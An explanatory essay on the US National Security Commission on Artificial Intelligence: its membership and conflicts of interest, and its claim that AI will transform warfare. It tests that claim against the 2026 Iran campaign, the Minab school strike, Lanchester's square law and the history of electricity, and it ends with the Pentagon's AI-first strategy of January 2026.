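# The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the official American case that AI is transformative

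## The commission, its members and its report

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary body that the United States Congress created in 2018 to advise it and the President on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, chaired it. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, was vice chair. In March 2021 its 15 members approved a 756-page final report, in which they argued that AI would transform warfare and that the United States was unprepared. The commission closed in October 2021.

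Congress created the commission in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2019, the annual law that sets American defence policy. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) reproduces its mandate, which was to "consider the methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for security and defence. Congress therefore asked how to advance AI, not whether to. The subjects it listed for the commission include ethical concerns and the risks of military use, but national competitiveness comes first. The members could recommend measures but not impose them.

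The commissioners began work in March 2019 and sent Congress an interim report that November, with 27 initial judgements and seven principles. The first two principles were that global leadership in AI is a national security priority and that adopting AI for national security is urgent. The last was that any American use of AI must have American values, including the rule of law, at its core. The commission defined AI as the ability of a computer system to solve problems and do tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. It set aside "artificial general intelligence", meaning machines that can do every intellectual task a person can, and concentrated on the "narrow" systems that already existed. Its case for AI's importance therefore did not depend, at that stage, on a forecast of human-level machines.

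Congress originally meant the commission to end in October 2020, but extended it by a year. The members published a draft of the final report in January 2021 and voted on the finished text on 1 March. NSCAI's *Final Report* has 16 chapters in two halves, "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition". Much of the rest consists of "Blueprints for Action", which include draft legislation and draft executive orders that Congress and the President could adopt with little change.

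The report's argument rests on three claims, which Schmidt and Work make in the opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. The first is that AI will transform warfare, so a country without AI throughout its forces, and without new ways of fighting, will be unable to defend itself against enemies who have both. The second is that the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) and the intelligence agencies must be "AI-ready" by 2025, with the skills, software and infrastructure to use AI routinely. The third is that the United States must win the AI competition that is sharpening its rivalry with China. Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for AI research "a modest down payment" and expected federal spending of hundreds of billions of dollars in the years to come.

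### The ideas behind the report

A framing is a choice about what kind of problem something is, and it makes some policies look natural and others odd. In the competition framing, AI policy is chiefly a contest between states that one side will win, so subsidies for domestic chip factories look like common sense and a joint safety agreement with the rival looks eccentric. If AI is seen as a hazard that every state shares, the agreement seems obvious and the race seems odd. AI can also be seen as a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, spreads across the whole economy and brings benefits slowly as organisations adapt to it. Training and procurement then matter more than which country is first. These descriptions can all be true at once, so facts alone seldom settle which of them should guide policy.

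In its interim report, NSCAI called AI "really a general purpose technology", but it also wrote that developments in AI "cannot be separated from the emerging strategic competition with China". Half of the final report took its title from that competition. *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022), a profile of Schmidt, notes that nobody had intended the commission to deal with China alone. Some of the push to focus on China may have come from outside advisers. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes a presentation to the commission that cast American AI policy as direct competition with China. Ben Winters was then counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that had sued for the commission's records. But one presentation among thousands of pages is weak evidence of what influenced the members, and Congress had put competitiveness first on their list before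 any of them joined.

The report's military half draws on older debates among strategists about revolutions in military affairs, which are changes in how armies fight so large that forces with the old organisation lose to forces with the new one. The usual example is the fall of France in 1940. Both sides had tanks, aircraft and radios, but Germany had combined them in fast-moving armoured divisions. Soviet officers developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, and Pentagon planners took it up in the early 1990s. It implies that new equipment achieves little until a force reorganises around it. Schmidt and Work similarly named the shortage of skilled people, ahead of any shortage of machines, as the greatest obstacle to putting AI into service.

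Officers often add a distinction that they trace to Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist. The nature of war is what all wars have in common, namely organised violence for a political purpose, between opponents who each have a will of their own, amid fear and chance. The character of war is how people fight in a particular period, including their weapons, speed and formations. On the orthodox view, only the character changes, and it does so constantly. The claim that AI will change the character of war is therefore large but familiar. The claim that it will change war's nature is far stronger, since it implies that machines could remove fear, chance or political purpose from war.

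The commission drew most directly on the Third Offset strategy, which Work had promoted as deputy secretary. An offset uses a technological lead to make up for an enemy's advantage, usually in numbers. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to balance the larger Soviet army. From the 1970s it turned to stealth aircraft, better sensors and precision-guided weapons. By 2014 China and Russia had precision weapons too, and Work proposed AI and autonomous systems, with people and machines in teams that could decide and act faster than an opponent. The commission's interim report also presents "human-machine collaboration and teaming" as a central use of AI. An offset depends on having a lead, which helps to explain the report's alarm. Work warned at the March 2021 meeting that the American military could lose its technical advantage within a decade, according to Defense One's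 *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021).

### Who sat on it

The chairs and ranking members of six congressional committees nominated twelve of the commissioners. The secretary of defense chose two and the secretary of commerce one. The table follows the list in NSCAI's final report and gives the posts commissioners held during the commission's work.

| Commissioner | Post | Nominated by |
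|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Schmidt Futures; former chief executive, Google | Mac Thornberry (R), House Armed Services |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Former deputy secretary of defense | Jack Reed (D), Senate Armed Services |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | Devin Nunes (R), House Intelligence |
| Steve Chien | Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Adam Schiff (D), House Intelligence |
| Mignon Clyburn | Former federal communications commissioner | Frank Pallone (D), House Energy and Commerce |
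| Chris Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel | Mark Warner (D), Senate Intelligence |
| Ken Ford | Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce Committee |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | John Thune (R), Senate Commerce |
| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft | Adam Smith (D), House Armed Services |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden (R), House Energy and Commerce |
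| Gilman Louie | Partner, Alsop Louie Partners | Wilbur Ross, secretary of commerce |
| William Mark | SRI International | James Mattis, secretary of defense |
| Jason Matheny | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Richard Burr (R), Senate Intelligence |
| Katharina McFarland | Former assistant secretary of defense for acquisition | Jim Inhofe (R), Senate Armed Services |
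| Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI | James Mattis, secretary of defense |

Four of the fifteen commissioners were serving executives of Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the chair had run Google. Two Republicans, a Democrat and a member of President Trump's cabinet nominated the four executives.

### The conflict-of-interest criticism

These companies compete for government contracts, and the commission advised the government to spend much more on AI. Winters concluded that the firms stood to profit from their own executives' advice. The objection holds even if everyone acted in good faith, because people who sell a product tend to believe in it, and a panel with many such people may never hear the case for buying less.

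The commissioners' first answer was that members had recused themselves where their interests were closest. VentureBeat reported from the final vote that Moore and Horvitz abstained on chapters 2 and 11. These were sensible chapters to choose, since chapter 2, titled "Foundations of Future Defense" in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), deals with the groundwork for military AI, and chapter 11 with speeding up AI innovation. Horvitz told the meeting that he had also kept out of developing the recommendations on the government's relations with the private sector. But VentureBeat named no other abstainers, although Catz and Jassy ran companies in the same market. Vendors also had an interest in the rest of the report, because its general message is that the government should adopt AI faster.

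Schmidt's investments drew more specific criticism. The news outlets CNBC and Protocol published investigations of them in October 2022, and Senator Elizabeth Warren used both in a letter to the secretary of defense that December. Warren (2022) wrote that Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed Rebellion Defense and Duality Technologies. The Air Force selected Rebellion Defense for contracts worth up to $950 million, and Duality won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency while Schmidt still chaired the commission. Warren also quoted Schmidt's boast that the commission had helped to get one bill "modified by $200 billion".

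The letter has limits as evidence. Warren worked from press reports, and "up to $950 million" is a ceiling, so it is a poor guide to what Rebellion Defense received. She alleged a clear conflict of interest, but she directed much of her complaint at the Pentagon for lax supervision. She closed with ten questions, including whether Schmidt had received any waiver from the ethics rules.

Schmidt had told the government a good deal about his holdings in a 38-page ethics form, and Warren acknowledged that he had disclosed one of the investments at issue, a stake in the logistics company Beacon. But when EPIC requested the commission's records, the government withheld the entire form, according to Winters. Members of Congress and the public who read the report therefore could not weigh Schmidt's advice against his holdings, as ethics officials could.

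*Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, published by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project in April 2024, traced nearly $17 million that Schmidt's family foundation had put into an investment fund in 2019. The fund sent money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI companies in its portfolio. In its final report in 2021, the commission cited Hillhouse as an example of what the West was competing against. The watchdog group also obtained emails from September 2019 in which an employee of Schmidt's asked the commission's staff to suggest people for him to meet in China "in a personal capacity", and a research director agreed to help. Federal ethics rules forbid the use of official staff time for private ends, so the emails raise a fair question about conduct. They do little to support the theory that money shaped the commission's advice. If anything,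 an investor in Chinese AI had a reason to play down the rivalry with China, which Schmidt instead played up.

Secrecy made these matters harder to judge. EPIC established that the full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020, each time behind closed doors and without public notice. EPIC requested records, received none, and sued on 27 September 2019 under the Freedom of Information Act and the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The first requires an agency to hand over existing documents on request. The second requires an advisory body to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its papers as it works.

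The government's lawyers first argued that the commission was not an "agency" and so was not subject to the first law. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this in December 2019. They then argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected that too in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), where he compared the commission to Janus, the Roman god who looks both ways. He dismissed some of EPIC's other claims because the commission, as a purely advisory body, lacked the independent authority that those claims required. The two sides settled the remaining claims in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

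The preface to the final report presents transparency as one of NSCAI's two guiding principles. The figures are respectable: the commission held five public sessions with about 15 hours of deliberation, released more than 2,500 pages in answer to requests, and opened more than 700 pages of drafts to comment. The preface omits the court orders. According to EPIC (2020), the commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, seven weeks after McFadden's second ruling. By then Congress had had the seven principles and the 27 initial judgements for eight months, so although the public could comment on the recommendations, the members had already settled the framing in private.

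A better defence is that the government needed people who knew the technology, and most of them worked for companies. Chien, whose research laboratory had no cloud services to sell, told Defense One that the country needed academics, contractors, technology firms and small businesses. Horvitz pointed to the commission's consultations with civil society groups. All 15 members, including the academics and former officials, reached consensus on the report. Parts of it also do not fit the description of a sales brochure. Schmidt and Work worried that "only a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to afford the largest breakthroughs, and the report treats concentration in the AI industry as a threat to American competitiveness. Even here the interests are hard to separate, because one of the remedies was shared access to cloud computing, which Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle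 sell.

If the commission's membership biased the report, the most likely sign would be an omission. EPIC had urged the commission to propose binding limits on the use of AI for Congress to enact, and complained that the final text contained none. The report does include softer safeguards, among them risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems and a task force to recommend legal restrictions. A panel of civil liberties lawyers would probably have gone further, though a panel of generals might not have gone this far. The commission's membership is not by itself a reason to think its claims are false, but it is a good reason to check them against independent evidence.

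### The Special Competitive Studies Project

The commission's mandate ran out at the start of October 2021. Within days Schmidt announced a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), that would also cover other emerging technologies and their effects on the economy and society. He modelled it on the Special Studies Project of the 1950s, which the Rockefeller family funded and Henry Kissinger directed. According to the Tech Transparency Project, SCSP hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff, including the executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, who became head of SCSP. Its board included Work and Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had nominated Schmidt to the commission.

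Schmidt was still SCSP's chair and main funder in June 2025, when Fortune (2025) covered the AI exposition it hosts in Washington for officials and companies. The money comes through the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the foundation that also invested in the Hillhouse fund. Winters called SCSP a privatised version of the commission. The two statutes that EPIC used against the commission apply to government bodies, so they give the public no right to attend SCSP's meetings or read its files.

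## The claim that AI will transform warfare

The military case occupies chapter 3 of the final report, and NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* is the official summary of it. Together with the report's executive summary, it makes this argument:

1. AI speeds up the work of finding targets, deciding what to do about them and striking them, and it makes the identification of targets more accurate.
2. People without AI cannot defend themselves against opponents who act at that speed.
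3. Military advantage therefore depends less on the size of forces and more on data, algorithms, networks and ways of fighting that make use of them.
4. Armed forces that lack AI, or that acquire it without changing how they fight, will lose to forces that have done both.

The first premise concerns what officers call the kill chain, the steps from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result. Information usually passes from a sensor through several people, one after another, to a weapon. NSCAI expected AI to automate some of the middle steps, and later to turn the chain into a web in which many sensors feed many weapons at once. The examples given for the second premise are cyber attacks, drone swarms and missiles, which may come too fast for human operators. The executive summary calls facing opponents who attack this fast without AI "an invitation to disaster".

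NSCAI expected AI to transform warfare through its use in every part of military work, from undersea warfare to the back office, rather than through a single decisive weapon. It proposed that people remain in command. AI would mostly complement them, a human would authorise the use of autonomous weapons, and the forces would keep to "mission command", in which a commander sets the aim and subordinates decide how to reach it.

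The claim about force size is the boldest. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* quotes the final report's prediction that "warfare will pit algorithm against algorithm". In 2020, the commissioners had similarly forecast a contest in which speed and accuracy would count for more than traditional military factors. But AIwire's *AI Panel Seeks to Define Algorithmic Warfare* (2020) reports that one member, when asked whether algorithmic warfare would overtake conventional warfare, described AI as a tactical adjunct to conventional fighting, which is much less than a transformation.

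The argument also has a gap, because faster targeting wins wars only if slow targeting was holding a force back. An air force that is short of missiles, for example, gains little from a longer list of targets.

### Speed and accuracy in the Iran campaign

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and the American part of the campaign was the largest test so far of the first two premises. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude inside the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that it generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, at more than twice the tempo of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

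Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at Palantir's own conference that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. He said it also picked the unit best placed to strike each target and drafted plans of attack, including the munitions to use. His description, reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, closely matches NSCAI's forecast for the middle of the kill chain.

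It is less clear how much of the speed came from Claude. According to The New York Times (2026), the model does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The system also did not have to find 1,000 targets from scratch, because Central Command keeps a list that the United States has built up over decades. The premise about speed still holds, since people are slow at sorting and matching. But the campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day (13,000 in 38 days), while Kane and Chaudhry, citing a book on Maven, report a capacity of 5,000 targets a day. The supply of targets probably did not limit the campaign for most of its length.

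The evidence on accuracy is worse for NSCAI's case. In Pentagon data from 2024, which Military Times cited after the war began, Maven identified objects with roughly 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for a field that changes so quickly, and recognising an object in an image is only one part of choosing a target. They still contradict the assumption that a faster system is also more accurate.

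On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. An American official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation but had released no findings more than 120 days after the strike (Associated Press, 2026). In late October the inquiry was still unpublished and the role of AI unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the strike therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

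Those officials say American intelligence had classified the site as an Iranian naval facility and nobody corrected the old record. An analyst noted in 2019 that the site had changed, but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, nobody saw the note because the military's systems did not exchange data. Bloomberg reported in September that investigators also blamed outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarises that report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline overstates the finding, since AI was only one of several failures listed.

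*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the files on potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson answered that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

EconoTimes, again citing Bloomberg, adds that Maven recommended the site as a target. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said the site had probably been on the American target list already. Both accounts could be true, because software that ranks targets from an old list can recommend targets that were listed by mistake. The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that some people relied on Maven for a check that its maker says it was not meant to perform.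 Nobody has shown that Claude or Maven misidentified a school as a base.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video message that humans always make the final decision on targets, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*. But 1,000 targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. That pace suggests why human approval can become cursory, though 86 seconds is not the time each target received, since many reviewers work at once and lawyers may have examined some targets long before. Kane and Chaudhry warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, which they think grows when a model writes fluently and supplies precise coordinates.

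Minab shows that accuracy depends on maintaining data, which NSCAI itself listed first among the sources of advantage. It does not establish whether AI made the campaign as a whole more or less accurate, because that would take an error rate for all 13,000 strikes and another for a comparable campaign without AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, so its commanders evidently think that more AI, used for a different task, is part of the remedy.

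The campaign is weak evidence about whether AI helps win wars. NSCAI's prediction concerns capable opponents, only one of which has AI and new ways of fighting. The United States had far greater air power than Iran before it had Maven, and in 2003 it defeated Iraq's army within weeks without any language model. Strike totals also measure effort, not whether the strikes destroyed what mattered or changed any decision by Iran's government.

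### Force size and Lanchester's square law

A study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, is relevant to a war between more equal sides. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) consider how AI could affect four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. Their assessment of quantity, which like the rest of the study they call preliminary, is almost the opposite of NSCAI's.

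The reasoning uses a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the start of the First World War. Suppose that A and B are the numbers of aircraft on two sides, and that *a* and *b* are the rates at which one aircraft on each side destroys enemies. Side A then loses aircraft at the rate *b* × B, and side B at the rate *a* × A. It follows that *a*A² − *b*B² stays constant throughout the battle, so side A wins if *a*A² is larger than *b*B². In words:

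fighting strength = quality × number²

The number of aircraft is squared because each extra aircraft adds to its own side's fire and also spreads the enemy's fire over one more target.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* recounts the study's example from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang. In the study's model, one jet had a strength of 9 × 1² = 9, and three Mustangs had the same strength, 1 × 3² = 9. The jets' ninefold advantage in quality therefore made up for being outnumbered 3 to 1, but at any higher ratio the Mustangs would be stronger.

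AI makes it cheaper to field large numbers of aircraft. An aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. ScienceBlog reports the study's estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. For the same money a country could have 4.7 times as many aircraft, and since 4.7² is about 22, they could win even if each enemy aircraft were 20 times as lethal. The RAND team thinks the Me 262's 9 to 1 advantage is probably about as large as anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent.

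The square law simplifies combat by assuming that every aircraft can fire at any enemy and that both sides fight on. In practice, a fast jet can refuse combat, and a cheap drone may lack the range to reach the fight. The law also leaves out the bases, communications and repair crews that a large fleet needs. But the general point, that the size of a force may matter more if AI makes adequate weapons cheap, does not depend on exact numbers.

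NSCAI had complained that the Pentagon still saw war as a contest of "massed forces and monolithic platforms". The RAND analysis supports the complaint about platforms, since it gives good reason to doubt a force built around a few very expensive aircraft, but it also suggests a return to massed forces, made up of cheap machines. Algorithms would then matter partly because they let a country use more weapons than it has pilots, and factory capacity would matter as much as software quality. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States could benefit from mass too, because large quantities of cheap unmanned systems could help it defeat an opponent whose existing forces outnumber its own.

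The study is closer to NSCAI's view on command. It predicts that mission command will survive, because headquarters and forward units will still each know things the other does not, even with faster analysis. It casts more doubt on the idea that AI will make the battlefield transparent, because an army could also use AI to coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. Even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have, so an opponent who hides well could reduce the advantage in speed and accuracy that NSCAI's argument starts from.

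### How quickly electricity changed armies

NSCAI expected AI to transform warfare soon and warned that the American lead could disappear within a decade. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, then political scientists at Oxford, dispute the timing. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology and use the example of electricity to work out how such a technology changes armed forces. They conclude that the effects are broad, that many arrive indirectly through higher industrial productivity, and that the largest come late.

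Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio, electric control of guns and, through electrified factories, far more of everything. It did not produce the rays and currents that writers in the 1880s and 1890s imagined would kill whole armies. Even experts foresaw little of how electricity would change warfare. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions to his name, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military usefulness at all.

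Militaries took decades to adopt radio fully. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet received wireless sets in 1900, and navies first used them in war in 1904. The British navy still had only a patchy worldwide network by 1914, and Germany did not equip its air force fully with radio until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to make radio part of its operations because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

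Ding and Dafoe also compare Russia with Britain before the First World War. Russia's submarines compared fairly well with Britain's, but Russia had a weak electrical industry, few trained people and very poor army communications. At Tannenberg in 1914 the Germans could read Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. Ding and Dafoe infer that countries need a wide base of ordinary engineers to benefit from a technology with many uses, such as electricity, while a narrow one such as the submarine requires fewer of them. This agrees with NSCAI's emphasis on skills, though it makes elite researchers less important.

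If AI follows the same timetable from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. The campaign in Iran seems to count against this forecast, since a major headquarters was using a language model in war only a few years after such models became widely known. Ding and Dafoe argue, however, that people often confuse rapid progress in a technology with rapid adoption. Radio was first used in war sixteen years after Hertz's demonstration, but decades before every service relied on it. One command's use of one platform in Iran may be a similar early case.

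AI may spread faster than electricity did, because a new model can reach existing computers in days, whereas electrification meant rebuilding ships and factories. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge some evidence that waiting times for general-purpose technologies have shortened. They also rest their theory on a single historical case, so their date is much less well supported than their point about organisations. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre where commissioner Jason Matheny worked, judged AI by the four components of a revolution in military affairs: new technology, new military systems, new operations and new organisation. They doubted that it would fundamentally reshape military affairs. In Iran the new technology and systems were plain to see, but the campaign was still one of aircraft and missiles against fixed sites.

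NSCAI's position on whether AI is comparable to electricity is unclear. Its executive summary states that AI "is not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity", apparently because AI is a larger matter. The next sentence applies to AI Thomas Edison's description of electricity as "a field of fields" whose secrets would reorganise the life of the world. Edison's words are evidence about AI only if the two technologies are comparable, in which case AI should also be expected to take effect slowly, as electricity did.

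### *The Age of AI* and its sequel

Eight months after the final report, Schmidt made a different argument in *The Age of AI* (2021), a book he wrote in a private capacity with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The book is chiefly about how AI changes the way people gain knowledge and make decisions, while the commission had examined its effect on fighting. An AI system can find a winning chess move or a new antibiotic in ways no person has tried, and often nobody can explain how it did so. People may then have to choose between accepting conclusions they cannot check and giving up the benefits.

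This concern began with Kissinger. In "How the Enlightenment Ends", a 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*, he described how a conference talk about a program that played the board game Go had alarmed him. He argued that the Enlightenment had started with philosophical ideas that a new technology, printing, then spread, whereas AI had arrived before any philosophy existed to guide it.

The book's chapter on security applies the idea to the balance of power. During the Cold War each side could count the other's missiles, estimate what they would do and sign treaties limiting their number. AI is harder to count, predict and limit. It is software with both civilian and military uses, it spreads easily, and it can do great damage. A rival can conceal it, copy it or improve it by further training, and a system that learns may surprise even its owner. AI weakens deterrence because a threat works only if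 the other side can judge it, but revealing a digital weapon may help the target block it. It also makes arms control harder because inspectors have little to count.

The authors still thought restraint was worth pursuing. They proposed that rival powers talk regularly about the kinds of war they wished to avoid, and they called for new attention to the unsolved problems of nuclear strategy. They said that states should define their own doctrines and limits for AI, and that nuclear powers should review their command and warning systems for weaknesses. They also wanted governments to agree on ways to gain time for decisions in a crisis, and the leading powers to consider how to limit the spread of military AI.

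This argument is in tension with the commission's. If nobody can measure AI power reliably, nobody can be very sure who is ahead, or that a force with more AI will win. A government that slows its decisions in a crisis also gives up some of the speed that the commission values in chapter 3.

The technology scholars Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman attacked the book's premise in *The American Prospect* in December 2021. They thought it presented AI as a mysterious new form of intelligence and so distracted readers from the few companies that own the data and computing power behind it. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so the authors' interest in machines that exceed human understanding now seems less fanciful. But Minab partly supports the reviewers, because investigators reportedly found a neglected database, too few staff and a supplier that disclaimed responsibility,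 all of which people can understand and correct.

Kissinger died in November 2023, and the sequel, *Genesis*, appeared a year later with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, as co-authors. It looks further ahead, to machines more intelligent than people. It asks whether humans should alter themselves to keep up or try to give the machines human values, and it expresses caution about altering humans. *Genesis* also warns that the approach of superintelligence could make rival states dangerously suspicious, because none would know how close the others were. In 2019 the commission had set aside the question of such machines.

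## What "AI-ready by 2025" meant and what happened

NSCAI defined an AI-ready military as one whose personnel have "baseline digital literacy" and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The definition measures skills and equipment but not success in winning battles or hitting the right targets, so a force could meet it and still fight badly. The commissioners knew this and also asked for new ways of fighting.

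The definition also has no thresholds. It gives no number of people who must be literate and no test of literacy, so nobody can tell from the definition alone whether the United States became AI-ready. NSCAI left the numbers to the Pentagon, which was to set performance goals for AI and digital readiness by the end of 2021. The model for these goals was ordinary military readiness, a measure Congress already relies on in debates about defence budgets.

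### The targets and their outcomes

The design of a joint network, open to all the services and able to carry AI applications, was also due by the end of 2021. By 2025 the Pentagon was to have a shared digital system, a trained workforce and faster ways of buying technology. GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* quotes the commissioners' view that the country was a "long way from being 'AI-ready'".

The commission wanted 3.4 per cent of the defence budget to go to science and technology. It also wanted annual spending on military AI research to rise from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion by 2025, Marine Corps Times reported. It called for civilian agencies to spend $32 billion a year on AI research by 2026. It proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House to direct national strategy and a Digital Service Academy to train civil servants in technology. The vice president would chair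 the council, according to Defense One.

The outcome is clearest for civilian research funding, which fell far short of the commission's target. The federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. That is about a fifth of the $16 billion the commission had wanted by then, and spending would have had to grow almost tenfold in a year to reach $32 billion. Private investment in American AI was far larger, passing $109 billion in 2024, although NSCAI had doubted in its January 2021 draft that even large technology firms could make the investments needed to stay ahead.

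Military research spending is harder to judge. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them. That is a different category from AI research, so it cannot be compared with the $8 billion target.

Two official documents from 2026 give indirect evidence about the other proposals. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11, on 5 June.

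| Proposal of 2021 | What happened | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness goals and a joint network design by the end of 2021 | No measure of the outcome | None |
| $8 billion a year for military AI research by 2025 | No comparable figure | None |
| $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026 | About $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025 | CSIS |
| An AI delivery team in each combatant command | In January 2026 the Pentagon told each command to name one "AI Integration Lead" | Department of War |
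| Technology Competitiveness Council | Memorandum 11 gives no such council a role | White House |
| Digital Service Academy and a civilian reserve of technologists | Memorandum 11 orders work on a reserve of AI experts, but no academy | White House |

Some of the commission's advice had taken effect before its final report appeared. For example, Congress had used the 2021 defence act to create a steering group on emerging technology much like the one the commissioners wanted.

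Documents from 2026 suggest that the foundations were still unfinished at the end of 2025. In the January strategy, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, wrote of "rapidly completing" the Pentagon's infrastructure, data, models, policies and talent for AI. He gave the services 30 days to hand over their data catalogues, which a Pentagon memo had required since May 2021. In June, Trump ordered officials to develop an AI curriculum for national security staff within 120 days, although under the commission's timetable the workforce should already have been trained.

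The Pentagon did better on access to software. Its GenAI.mil platform is meant to give all three million civilian and military personnel access to leading commercial models. Central Command's use of Claude in Iran shows that at least one headquarters could use AI in a real campaign. By 2026 the armed forces had more capable tools than the commission had described, but they were still working on the data and training that the commission thought must come first.

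### The AI-first strategy of January 2026

Hegseth replaced the goal of being AI-ready with being "AI-first". He asked the Pentagon to rebuild each of its processes the way it would have been designed if current AI had existed at the time. The commission had also wanted new operational concepts, but Hegseth applied the idea to everything from tactics to office work.

Seven "pace-setting projects" are supposed to show how this works:

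- Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps, for work from campaign planning to the kill chain.
- Ender's Foundry builds simulations.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant concerns deterrence, though the strategy describes it too vaguely to show what it would produce.
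- GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial models.
- Enterprise Agents automates administrative work.

Each project has a single accountable leader who reports every month. Hegseth set a six-month deadline, early July 2026, for first demonstrations. He also wanted the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so a company cannot forbid a use that the law permits.

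Much of this resembles the commission's advice. NSCAI had told senior officials to "accept higher uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies" and had wanted AI in major exercises. Hegseth ordered a budget review of any exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI.

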